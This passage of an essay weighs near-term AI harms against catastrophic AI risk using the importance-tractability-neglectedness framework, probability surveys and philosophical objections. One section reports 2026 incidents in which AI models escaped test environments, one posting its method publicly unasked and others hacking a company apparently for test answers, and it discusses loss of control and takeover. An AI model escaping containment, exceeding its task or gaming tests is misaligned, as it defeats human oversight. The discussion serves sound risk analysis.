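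- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness cancels out the percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources. This leaves the good done per extra person, or marginal value.

Neglectedness is the least intuitive of the three factors. If 100 people work on a problem, one more person increases the effort by 1 percent. If 10,000 people work on it, one more increases the effort by 0.01 percent, so the newcomer does a hundredth as much good if importance and tractability are the same.

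### An invented example

The following two problems are simplified, and the numbers are invented to show how the formula works. Problem A is biased medical triage in hospitals worldwide. A full solution would add 2 million years of healthy life. Five thousand people work on it, and doubling their number for a year would solve 10 percent of it. That would add 200,000 years of healthy life, or 40 for each newcomer.

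Problem B is a 1 percent risk that AI kills all 8 billion people now alive, who would otherwise live another 40 years on average. Removing the risk would save an expected 3.2 billion life-years, which is 1 percent of 320 billion. 1,100 people work on the problem, and doubling their number for a year would solve 1 percent of it, cutting the risk from 1 percent to 0.99 percent. That would save an expected 32 million life-years, or about 29,000 for each newcomer. One more person therefore does about 700 times as much good on B as on A.

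But if the risk is 0.01 percent and doubling the work removes only 0.01 percent of it, a newcomer to B adds about 3 life-years, and A is the better choice.

| Risk in problem B | Share of B that doubling solves | Life-years per extra person on B | Life-years per extra person on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | About 29,000 | 40 |
| 1% | 0.01% | About 290 | 40 |
| 1% | 0.0014% | About 40 | 40 |
| 0.01% | 1% | About 290 | 40 |
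| 0.01% | 0.01% | About 3 | 40 |

The ranking depends on two numbers that nobody can measure well: the size of the extinction risk and the share of it that more work would remove. The 10 percent for triage is also a guess, but researchers could check it by measuring how much bias earlier projects removed. They have no similar way to check how much a second group of 1,100 people would reduce the extinction risk.

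80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points mean a factor of ten. It is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems differ by at least four points, or a factor of 100, and treats differences of three points or less as close calls. In the top row of the table, B scores nearly six points higher than A. The other rows are all close calls, including the one where A scores higher. 80,000 Hours also doubts the largest differences between its own scores, partly because an extreme score may be a mistake.

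### How far the guesses can go wrong

*ITN 201* (Lizka, 2025) recommends testing an estimate by asking which worldviews would push several inputs in the same direction. Someone who is skeptical of the idea of AI catastrophe, for example, will probably lower both uncertain numbers, since she thinks the danger is unlikely and that researchers can't prepare for machines they don't understand. The bottom row of the table is therefore less contrived than it looks. The two numbers can also move in opposite directions, because some people think the difficulty of the problem makes the risk high.

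Lizka often finds such estimates to be "conclusion-laundering", in which people turn an opinion they already held into numbers that look like independent evidence. She trusts the framework most for narrow, similar problems that people can imagine solving, such as malaria and diabetes. Biased triage and human extinction fit that description very poorly.

Some argue that tractability varies less than one might fear. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of nuclear fusion. He supposes that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that success would be worth $1 trillion a year, and that there is an even chance of success by the time resources reach 100 times their present level. One version of his formula then gives about $22 of benefit for every extra dollar. If an even chance of success instead required 10,000 times the present resources, the benefit would only halve, because the formula divides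 by the logarithm of that multiple.

Kwa (2022) makes a more general argument in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, which Lizka summarises. The argument assumes that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem. If a problem is ten times less tractable than a typical one, it takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to make as much progress as one doubling makes on the typical problem. Few solvable problems seem that hard. Problems ten times more tractable than usual are also rare, since a single doubling would solve most of such a problem.

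If this range applies to the invented example, doubling the work on B solves at least 0.1 percent of the problem, a hundredth of the share for A. At a 1 percent risk, a newcomer to B would add at least 2,900 life-years, far more than a newcomer to A. At a 0.01 percent risk, the minimum would be 29 life-years, slightly below the figure for A. People would still have to argue about the size of the risk, but much less about whether the research helps.

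However, the range applies to problems that people can solve, while a newcomer joins a particular approach. Lizka thinks that no amount of technical alignment research could reduce the danger from rogue AI to about zero, and that some approaches may achieve nothing. If current research turns out to be irrelevant to the systems that become dangerous, doubling it will solve nothing, no matter how tractable most other problems are.

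Moorhouse (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, adds that uncertainty about a problem's difficulty usually lowers the value of joining the effort to solve it. One more researcher would be decisive if a problem were known to need exactly 1,101 and already had 1,100, but almost certainly not if it might need any number from 500 to a million. Moorhouse suggests that the difficulty of open questions in AI alignment may be similarly uncertain.

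Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) shows how the foundation that grew out of GiveWell's project uses the three factors now. The foundation gives importance significantly more weight than it did a decade ago and tractability somewhat less, because tractability is hard to predict over several years. For instance, it funded campaigns for more housing when the cause looked intractable, and they later won major changes in New York and California. It is sensible not to give up on such causes too early, but a factor that is hard to estimate affects the formula's result as much as one that is easy to estimate. If the share of the problem solved might be 1 percent or 0.001 percent, giving tractability less weight hides that uncertainty without reducing it.

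### Whether neglectedness adds anything

In *Against neglectedness*, Arepo (2017) objects that the formula works only because its middle terms cancel. One could multiply the good done per dragon in Westeros by the number of dragons per extra dollar, and the dragons would cancel too. A commenter replied that people split marginal value into importance, tractability and neglectedness because they find these easier to estimate and compare than the whole. That seems right for problem A, since hardly anyone has an intuition about how many life-years one more triage researcher would add, but someone could count the researchers already working on it.

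*tlevin's quick takes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls neglectedness "just a heuristic for tractability". The number of people already working on a problem is evidence about whether another person would help, because the earlier ones probably took the best opportunities. On this view, neglectedness may help someone scan thousands of causes, but once she is seriously considering one, she should ask directly how much progress more work would produce, given the field's current state.

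The average over a doubling can differ from this slope. Another commenter on Arepo's post imagines a village where everyone has received $2,000. The first $1,000 gave each person 5 units of benefit and the second gave 4. A third would give 3, a fourth 2 and a fifth 1, for a total of 15. Doubling the amount to $4,000 would add 3 + 2 = 5 units, a third of the total. Another $1,000 is half of that doubling, so the formula gives 15 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 2.5 units. The true figure is 3. The formula underestimates it by averaging over the whole doubling, when the first half does more good than the second.

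The same correction applies to the invented example. If every doubling solves the same share of a problem, the next person achieves about 1.44 times the average per person over the whole doubling. A newcomer to A then adds about 58 life-years instead of 40, and a newcomer to B about 42,000 instead of 29,000. The ranking stays the same because both figures rise by the same proportion. It could change if returns fell much faster in one field than in the other.

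*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* (2018) points out that even where returns diminish, a neglected problem isn't necessarily the better choice. Well-informed funders may have crowded into a cause because it is unusually good. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only when other people have bad reasons for staying away. Its main example of a bad reason is that society undervalues future generations.

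That reasoning can also favour near-term harms. Coefficient Giving notes that neglected causes often involve people who lack resources and influence. It says that cancer causes about eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but gets about 100 times as much research funding. A hospital might neglect bias in a program because the patients harmed by the bias have little power to complain.

### When a problem is too neglected

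Being the only person working on a problem can be a disadvantage. In *A cause can be too neglected*, Šimčikas (2020) describes looking into the welfare of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes, which almost nobody was working on. He first counted this neglect in favour of the two causes, then realised how much a newcomer would have to do before helping a single animal: learn the subject without a teacher, probably start an organisation staffed by beginners, and persuade donors to care about something they had never heard of. Someone who joins an established field can skip much of this.

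Commenters replied that the formula still holds, because set-up costs make tractability low at first. It breaks down only when nobody works on a problem, since any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (2025) makes this argument mathematically. It treats the factors as a chain of derivatives, or rates of change, which can describe a curve of any shape. The formula therefore doesn't require diminishing returns, though people who use neglectedness as a quick rule usually assume them.

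Feng thinks returns in most real cases follow an S-shaped curve, with progress slow at first, then fast, then slow again. New technologies and legislation can need a lot of work before they do any good, and then each further contribution may achieve more than the last. In that middle stretch, a newcomer should prefer the busier field. *Neglectedness is overrated* (2025) makes a similar argument from history, that abolitionists ended slavery by building broad coalitions, not by looking for an obscure cause. Even if this is right, the ten-thousandth member of a coalition may be less useful than the tenth researcher in another field.

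Arepo describes another exception, in which nearly all the benefit comes when people finish the last piece of the work. Safe advanced AI might be like this if any remaining mistake could be fatal. Early contributions then count as much as later ones, provided that somebody finishes. For a group that may run out of time, though, the expected value of joining depends on the chance of finishing.

William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder proposed a more general version in 2022, according to the EA Forum. They replace neglectedness with leverage, which describes how existing work raises or lowers the value of more work. Leverage handles S-shaped returns better, but someone still has to find out where on the curve a field is. The 5,000 people on problem A might have left a newcomer nothing useful to do, or they might have collected the data she needs and won the trust of the hospitals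 she needs to work with.

### Problems and projects

The formula ranks whole problems rather than the individual projects a researcher chooses between, and a problem's score can change with how narrowly it is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones. Fighting malaria looks better than improving global health, for example, because global health also includes less promising work. In the same way, heart attacks that triage programs miss might score much higher than biased triage as a whole.

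Lizka shows how someone could cheat in the other direction. Suppose a cause aims to vaccinate 100 people, and its supporters redefine it to include 100,000 more in a war zone who are almost impossible to reach. Importance rises about a thousandfold, and few people are working on the extra cases, so neglectedness hardly changes. If the supporters also assume that tractability can't fall by more than a factor of 100, the cause will look about ten times better, although the next dollar still goes to the same 100 people.

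A related mistake is to define a problem broadly when estimating its importance but narrowly when counting the people working on it. For problem B, someone might include every way that AI could kill everybody when estimating importance, but count only alignment researchers. If people in computer security, biosecurity and government also reduce the risk, and the true total is 11,000 people, a newcomer adds about 2,900 life-years instead of 29,000, even with the more optimistic guesses.

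Projects within a problem also vary widely in value. In the triage case, one week's repair work would save about five women. If each lived another 20 years, the repair would add 100 life-years, more than the average newcomer to problem A adds in a year. On the optimistic figures, an average week on problem B adds about 560 life-years, so a researcher comparing only expected life-years would still choose B. On the pessimistic figures, an average week on B adds only about three weeks of one person's life, far less than the repair. Neither average would be a good estimate of the value of her own project on B if it were a test that nobody was going to use.

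Lizka therefore suggests estimating a promising project's effects directly when possible. 80,000 Hours agrees that this makes sense where good data exist, as they do for many health programmes, but finds it extremely hard for original research and political campaigns. GiveWell noticed in 2013 that finding a field's good projects takes knowledge of the field, which is a reason to compare problems before projects. For example, a student choosing what to study for the next five years can't yet list the projects she will be offered at the end.

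### Personal fit

None of the three factors describes the person doing the work. Arepo thinks people should compare pairings of a cause and a person, because a few people often make most of the progress on a problem, and someone who does brilliant work in one field may be ordinary in another. A member of 80,000 Hours replied that the organisation already adds a score for personal fit, which can change a comparison by up to a factor of 100.

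How much this matters depends on the gap between the problems. With the optimistic figures, B scores about 700 times higher than A, so even the largest difference on that scale would not reverse the ranking. In the rows where B scores only about seven times higher, a researcher who is ten times better at checking medical software should work on A. 80,000 Hours says the best people in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, so a tenfold difference is plausible for some people. It also warns that people underestimate how interested and skilled they could become in a new subject.

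Feng adds that a field can have plenty of money and still lack people with a particular skill, and mentions AI safety as a possible example. A donor and a researcher may therefore rank the same two problems differently. If problem B has more grant money than good applicants, another million dollars might achieve little, while another good applicant might achieve a lot. If it has hundreds of good applicants for each job, another one would mostly take a job that somebody nearly as good would have filled.

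### Why a problem can fail the test and still matter

80,000 Hours considers mass immunisation of children extremely effective, but less likely to be a top opportunity for a new donor because governments and large foundations already pay for it. Immunisation is still important, and if governments stopped paying, it would quickly become one of the best things a donor could fund.

Similarly, Problem A's importance is 2 million life-years however many people work on it, but the value of one more person depends heavily on how many there already are. If only 50 people worked on it and doubling their number still solved 10 percent of the problem, a newcomer would add 4,000 life-years instead of 40. A field's work can therefore be very valuable even when one more person would add little.

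The ranking also changes as people act on it. 80,000 Hours says a large group should look for the best division of its members among problems, rather than send everyone to the top-ranked one. Suppose a planner could reassign all 6,100 people in the invented example, and each doubling of the people on a problem always solved the same share of it. She should assign only about 38 people to triage under the optimistic figures, but about 6,000 under the pessimistic ones, leaving fewer than 100 on catastrophe. She should keep some people on each problem in both cases because the first few do so much good. It is hard to believe, though, that 38 people could look after triage software in every hospital in the world.

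An individual researcher can't reassign anyone else. If she chooses B because 5,000 people already work on A, her reasoning depends on most of them staying on A, so she has no grounds for telling them that their work is a distraction.

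## Importance: near-term harms compared with catastrophe

The usual case for putting catastrophe first starts from its importance. It goes roughly like this:

1. There is a serious chance, perhaps 1 percent or more, that AI will kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity.
2. That would be vastly worse than all the near-term harms of AI put together.
3. The importance of preventing an outcome is its probability multiplied by how bad it would be.
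4. Therefore catastrophic risk is much more important than near-term harms.

A simple version of the argument for prioritizing catastrophe counts only people who are alive today. Another version counts trillions of people who may never exist, and critics often assume the argument must take that form.

### Counting only people now alive

About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills all of them amounts to 80 million expected deaths. This is an average, and by far the most likely outcome is that nobody dies. If the danger lasts for the rest of the century, near-term harms would have to kill about a million people a year to match that number, which is more than malaria kills. The measured cases give no evidence of a toll that high.

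Counting deaths understates near-term harms, though, because most of them hurt people in other ways, such as by putting them out of work. A fairer measure is how much worse they make people's lives. If extinction would take 40 years of life from the average person, a 1 percent risk of it is an expected loss of about five months per person. Near-term harms would be just as important if they made everyone's remaining life 1 percent worse, or made life 10 percent worse for one person in ten.

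That would be a great deal of harm, but the claim isn't absurd. Someone who thinks that chatbots, recommender systems and automated management are making hundreds of millions of people lonelier, angrier or poorer might believe it, though nobody has measured such an effect. The simple version of the argument depends heavily on the probability of extinction. If it is 10 percent, near-term harms would have to make everyone's life 10 percent worse, which is much harder to believe. If it is 0.1 percent, they would only have to make everyone's life 0.1 percent worse.

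The comparison also depends on when a catastrophe would happen. A catastrophe in 2090 would kill few of the people now alive, because most of them would already be dead. Someone who counts only people alive today should therefore give late catastrophes less weight, though one can count their grandchildren too without being a longtermist. If AI can replace the best human researchers as soon as the AI Futures Project expects, any danger from it will probably come within most people's lifetimes. The forecast is about AI's capabilities, so someone could accept it and still think a catastrophe unlikely.

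### How likely a catastrophe is

Published estimates differ widely. Fenwick and Qureshi (2025) collect several in *Risks From power-seeking AI Systems*, an 80,000 Hours profile. Some come from reviewers of philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. Others come from a 2022 tournament that included AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting competitions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the wording and results of a question that 1,321 AI researchers answered in 2023. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) provide newer figures in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 specialists in AI risk.

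| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers of Carlsmith's report, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | 0.00002% to over 77% |
| Carlsmith | The same | 2070 | 5%, later over 10% |
| Superforecasters who studied the report, 2023 | The same | 2070 | 0.3%, then 1% after discussion |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
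| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | The same | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of power | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI risk specialists, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% |

For a population of 8 billion, the tournament superforecasters' estimate implies about 30 million expected deaths from AI catastrophe, and the tournament experts' estimate implies 240 million. The estimate from Carlsmith's most sceptical reviewer implies 1,600. Anyone who agrees with that reviewer should conclude that near-term harms matter more, at least when counting only people alive today.

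The 21.5 percent in the last row is less alarming than it looks because it covers much smaller disasters. The specialists answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for each risk they knew about, read each other's reasons, and could then revise their answers. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations took no new precautions. Even with sensible precautions, every kind of risk stayed at 5 percent or higher, including discrimination, toxic content and loss of privacy.

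False information scored 3.44 out of 5 for expected severity, while dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks all scored 3.49. These close scores are weak evidence that near-term harms are nearly as important as extreme ones, because the top level of the scale covers everything from a million deaths to the end of humanity, which would kill 8,000 times as many people. Two risks can have almost the same score even if only one of them could kill everyone. A $100 billion loss also counts as catastrophic, even if nobody dies.

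The specialists in the survey saw more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment, and from environmental harm, even if organisations took sensible precautions. They therefore think that problems usually called near-term can also have extreme outcomes.

Saeri and colleagues warn that their panel consisted of specialists, who often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Forecasting tournaments that used a far higher threshold of around 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030. Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. At a public event at Harvard on AI and extinction, the median listener's initial estimate was around 50 percent, ten times the median among AI researchers.

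Nobody can check these numbers against experience, since AI has never caused an extinction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of similar houses, but extinction from AI has no comparable set of cases, and there is no accepted theory for calculating its probability.

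They are right that the estimates are imprecise. But a researcher who ignores the risk because she can't measure it acts as though it were close to zero, which is also a guess. The range from 0.4 to 5 percent covers the middle estimates of several groups, including some unsympathetic to the concern. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two prominent critics of the usual arguments, put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 percent. Fenwick and Qureshi comment that people would want somebody to work on making a plane safer if it had a 1 in 100 chance of crashing.

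### Whether AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also offer a reason to think the risk is low. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which brought large changes, but slowly. After a method is invented, companies have to build products with it, and people and institutions have to change how they work, which takes especially long where mistakes are dangerous. In slides on the subject, Narayanan expects AI to transform society over decades and says of catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

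This slowness would give people time to notice problems. In the standard thought experiment, someone tells a superintelligent machine to make paperclips and it takes over the world to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give a machine so much power without trying it on smaller jobs first. They argue that a robot that stole paperclips from a shop when told to fetch them quickly would never get to run a factory. They also predict that people will keep control of AI systems and use them as tools. They recommend making society more resilient, so that it can better withstand and recover from whatever goes wrong, and they think drastic measures against superintelligence could make things worse.

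The essay describes what its authors think is the median outcome, without trying to attach probabilities to it. Even if AI is a normal technology in the median outcome, there could still be a 5 percent chance that it isn't, and premise 1 requires only a chance of that size. But the essay also gives reasons to think that people would catch a dangerous system in time, and if those reasons are good, they make the bad outcome less likely.

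Several writers have replied to the essay. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of its claims, starting with the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong in doubting that the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But it argues that some of their predictions about how well AI can forecast and persuade have already proved false or soon will. It considers biological weapons the most concrete catastrophic risk. Fenwick and Qureshi doubt that AI systems will remain tools. They point out that AI did better alone than with a human partner in chess and in some tests of medical diagnosis, and argue that companies will therefore have a strong incentive to remove the human.

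80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* describes two relevant incidents from 2026. In the first, Anthropic researchers told an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, to try to escape from a restricted computer environment and email one of them. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. A few months later, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nobody had told them to escape. The case of the agent that broke into the Medicare website was similar.

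These cases count against the claim that people will keep control by trying AI on small jobs first, because the systems at OpenAI did harm during the trial. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories offers little protection against a model that escapes from the company building it. But the damage was small, and people found out and tightened their precautions, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. A break-in to find test answers is also very different from an attempt to take over the world. In May 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, noted that no major company had reported clear evidence of AI trying to undermine human control or seeking long-term power. 80,000 Hours repeats this but doesn't find it very reassuring, because such evidence might appear late, and a capable system might hide it.

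Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their position. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* answers a critic who agrees that AI's economic effects look normal so far but thinks the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons justifies restricting what companies may release. The essay argues that such restrictions have serious drawbacks and that governments should invest in resilience, which they have been reluctant to do. This disagreement is largely about remedies, since people who want to make society more resilient to engineered diseases are also working on catastrophic risk.

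The incidents make it very hard to defend a probability as low as the one given by Carlsmith's most sceptical reviewer. They are much less help in choosing between 0.5 percent and 10 percent, because the right figure depends on what more capable systems will do and whether people will stop them.

### Adding future generations

If humanity dies out, nobody will be born afterwards. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies would prevent trillions of possible lives. He argued that utilitarians should still put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the possible lives, whereas extinction loses all of them. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

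Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill applied this reasoning to present spending in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), which defends the view that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions we face. Their lowest estimate of how many people may live in the future was 100 trillion, which roughly assumes that humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. For AI, they assumed that a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe could be cut by 1 percent of its size, or one in 100,000, with $1 billion of well-chosen spending. Multiplying this by 100 trillion gives a billion lives, or one for every dollar. They compared this with insecticide-treated bed nets, which save a life for about $4,000.

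The same assumptions favor bed nets if one counts only people now alive. One in 100,000 of 8 billion people is 80,000 lives, at $12,500 each, so bed nets are about three times better. Someone who thinks the risk is as low as 0.1 percent therefore has to count future generations to justify choosing AI. But if the risk is 1 percent and the money still removes 1 percent of it, each life costs $1,250 to save, and AI is the better choice even without counting future generations.

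The longtermist argument for preventing extinction requires more than concern for people who will exist. That concern is enough to object to burying radioactive waste that will poison a town in 300 years, which almost everyone thinks would be wrong. But if humanity dies out, there will be no future people to suffer, and some philosophers think that nobody is worse off for never having been born. Someone with this view can still want to prevent extinction for the sake of people now alive, but she can't count the trillions of people who would never be born as part of the loss.

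Caring about the far future doesn't always mean focusing on extinction, either. In *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) expects humanity to lose more value through moral errors than through extinction. The blogger argues that nearly every past society did terrible things without noticing, and that a future one might do the same to animals or conscious machines across whole galaxies. Powerful AI might also let a few people seize control, or preserve today's values for ever.

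That gives longtermists some reason to care about harms that begin small and become permanent, as Prunkl and Whittlestone also suggested for the injustices of current algorithms. This reason would favour work on how AI concentrates power over work on a hiring program that its owner will replace in five years. The risk of permanent harm is even harder to estimate than the risk of extinction, because one has to guess both what future people will do and which moral view is right.

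### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people count, but disputes the arithmetic. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he uses a simple model in which humanity faces the same chance of extinction, r, in every century, and each century it survives has value v. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. Multiplying each century's value by the probability of surviving it, then adding the results, gives the whole future an expected value of v(1 − r)/r. If the risk is 20 percent per century, the future is worth only as much as four centuries.

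If someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk, the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything later, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r = f × v, which does not depend on r. Removing 1 percent of this century's risk is worth 1 percent of a century's value, and removing all of it is worth one century's value. When the risk is high, there is more of it to remove, but humanity would probably die out soon afterwards anyway.

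If 8 billion people live in every century, 1 percent of a century of human life is 8 billion life-years. Counting only people now alive, removing 1 percent of a 1 percent risk saves 32 million life-years. Counting future generations therefore still makes the work look 250 times more valuable in this case, but not the trillions of times that Bostrom's figures suggest.

The result depends on the risk staying constant. Many longtermists believe that humanity is going through an unusually dangerous period, which Thorstad and others call the "time of perils", and will be very safe afterwards. In that case, surviving this century could secure an enormous future. But for humanity to last another 10,000 centuries on average, the risk would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 per century and stay there. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given a good reason to expect this.

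A trustworthy superintelligence could perhaps guard against every other danger. But the astronomical version of the argument then requires AI to be very dangerous now and very protective later. The second claim is at least as speculative as the first, and safety researchers have spent much less time on it.

Thorstad's *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024) adds three objections to published calculations. One concerns the period over which risk is measured. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives, assuming a future of a billion years on Earth. This holds only if the cut applies to the risk over the entire billion years, but most projects affect only the next few decades. Humanity would need to keep the risk below about 1 in 500,000 in each of 10 million centuries to have even a 1 in 100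 million chance of lasting that long.

Another complaint is that people often ignore other risks. If AI makes up half of a constant risk, removing 1 percent of the AI risk is worth only 0.5 percent of the value of a century, because something else may kill everyone later. The last complaint is that the largest estimates assume humanity will fill whatever space it has. But birth rates in many countries are already too low to keep the population steady, and richer people have not generally chosen to have more children.

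These objections greatly weaken the claim that catastrophe is trillions of times more important than anything in the present. They barely affect the version of the argument that counts only people now alive, because it uses this century's risk and the present population. A safety researcher who believes the risk is several percent could accept everything Thorstad says and still justify her work. The objections are a much greater problem for a researcher who believes the risk is 0.01 percent and relies on the size of the future to justify working on it.

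### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Premise 3, that one should multiply probability by badness, causes trouble when the numbers become extreme. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who promises that if Pascal hands over his wallet, he will return the next day and use magic to give Pascal a vast number of extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie. But however small a probability he gives to the mugger keeping his promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

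Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it prefers any chance of a large enough prize, however small the chance, to a guaranteed good. Most people find fanaticism hard to accept, but it is also hard to avoid. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) describes a long series of trades, each of which slightly lowers the chance of winning and enormously increases the prize. Each trade looks sensible, but someone who accepts them all ends up with a tiny chance of an unimaginably large prize. To avoid this, they must at some point turn down a far larger prize because it is very slightly less likely.

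Current estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are far above this range. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is an ordinary probability in public safety. People insure their homes against fires that have less than a 1 percent chance of happening, and a government would ground an aircraft with a far smaller chance of crashing.

One person's work has a much smaller effect. In the optimistic version of the invented example, 1,100 new researchers reduce the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, so each of them lowers it by about 1 in 11 million. That is comparable to the chance that a single vote decides a large national election. Many people still think voting is worthwhile, because the election matters to millions of people and voters decide it together. Similarly, each researcher contributes to a joint effort that has a higher chance of success. Pascal's mugging is different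 because the mugger would almost certainly be lying even if a thousand people gave him their wallets.

One could therefore refuse to act on probabilities below some threshold and still support the field's work. Much would depend on where the threshold lies and whether it applies to each researcher or to all of them together, and nobody has a very satisfying answer. Curran's view is stricter for individuals. But the worry about fanaticism applies mainly to people who believe a project has almost no chance of helping and defend it by citing how many people could one day live across the galaxy.

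### Whether many smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that near-term harms could themselves lead to catastrophe. In what the paper calls an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it never recovers. The more usual picture is a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system causes one sudden disaster.

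The process has four steps. AI systems first cause local disturbances, such as a wave of convincing fake videos or the loss of many jobs in one industry. These disturbances spread because economies, governments and armies depend on each other. They then make each other worse. For example, unemployment makes people distrust the government, which responds with surveillance that deepens their distrust. Eventually society reaches a threshold beyond which even a modest shock would make it collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to glass under increasing pressure, which holds until it suddenly shatters.

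The paper illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Fake evidence is so common that people can no longer agree on basic facts. Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025 are gone, and the richest 0.1 percent own over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments can't restore order because nobody trusts official information. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

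One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier one, as COVID-19 showed when it spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic also showed how much disruption the world can recover from. The events that do most of the damage in the scenario, a cyberattack on three continents and a series of wars, would be disasters even in a healthy society. Distrust and poverty would plausibly make them worse, but it is less clear that they would prevent civilisation from ever recovering.

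Müller and Spielkamp's position paper for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, suggests a similar chain, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weaker democracies fail to cooperate, and humanity then can't deal with threats to its existence. They consider this about as plausible as catastrophe from misaligned AI. They suspect that longtermists neglect it because long, complicated causal chains are hard to model, but acknowledge that establishing this bias would take empirical research. Nobody seems to have put nearly as much effort into estimating the probability of either chain as has gone into estimating the probability of AI takeover.

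The accumulative account covers some near-term harms much better than others. The scenario includes fake images, insecure software, mass surveillance and rapid unemployment. It also includes discriminatory profiling, as one of the things that deepen inequality. If most large employers used the same biased program, they could shut a whole group out of work and give its members good reason to distrust the system. But Kasirzadeh says in a note that not all social risks have existential implications. For example, repairing one employment agency's unfair program would give some women the jobs they deserved but have no noticeable effect on whether civilisation survives.

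The account also changes the reason for caring about these harms. If surveillance matters because it could contribute to a collapse, its importance in that respect is instrumental. A researcher who relied on this reason would choose problems by how much they weaken society. She would probably work on power grids, trading systems and fake evidence, and might pass over an injustice that was very serious for its victims if they were too few or too powerless to cause unrest. Someone who thinks such injustices matter in themselves, as Casper does, should be cautious about using the risk of civilisational collapse to justify work on them.

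### The objection to a single focus

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Müller and Spielkamp, AlgorithmWatch, 2025) takes long-term risks seriously but opposes making superintelligence the sole focus of the debate. It argues that longtermists treat superintelligence as inevitable, when society could decide what to build, and that they use numbers that suggest more knowledge than anyone has. It also argues that their method looks neutral but favours whatever is easy to count over things like dignity and democratic legitimacy.

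The first complaint applies more to some company executives than to the argument from importance. An estimate of catastrophic risk already allows for the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence, or that people build it safely. If society can choose whether and how to build one, that is a reason to work on influencing the choice. The second complaint is fair, since estimates of the risk vary widely, but near-term harms are often hard to measure too.

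The third objection, from Müller and Spielkamp, is more fundamental. They say that once someone multiplies even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe by nearly infinite future generations, no present concern can compete, including respect for human rights. They are right about the version of the argument that relies on astronomical numbers of future people, and Thorstad's calculations give even those who count future lives a reason to share the objection. The version that counts only people now alive has no such overwhelming number, so it supports prioritising near-term harms if the risk of catastrophe is low enough.

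The appeal to rights is also a stronger objection to government policy than to a researcher's choice of topic. A government that let companies discriminate because extinction would be worse would be violating people's rights, or allowing others to, but a researcher who studies deceptive models instead of bias in hiring software violates nobody's rights.

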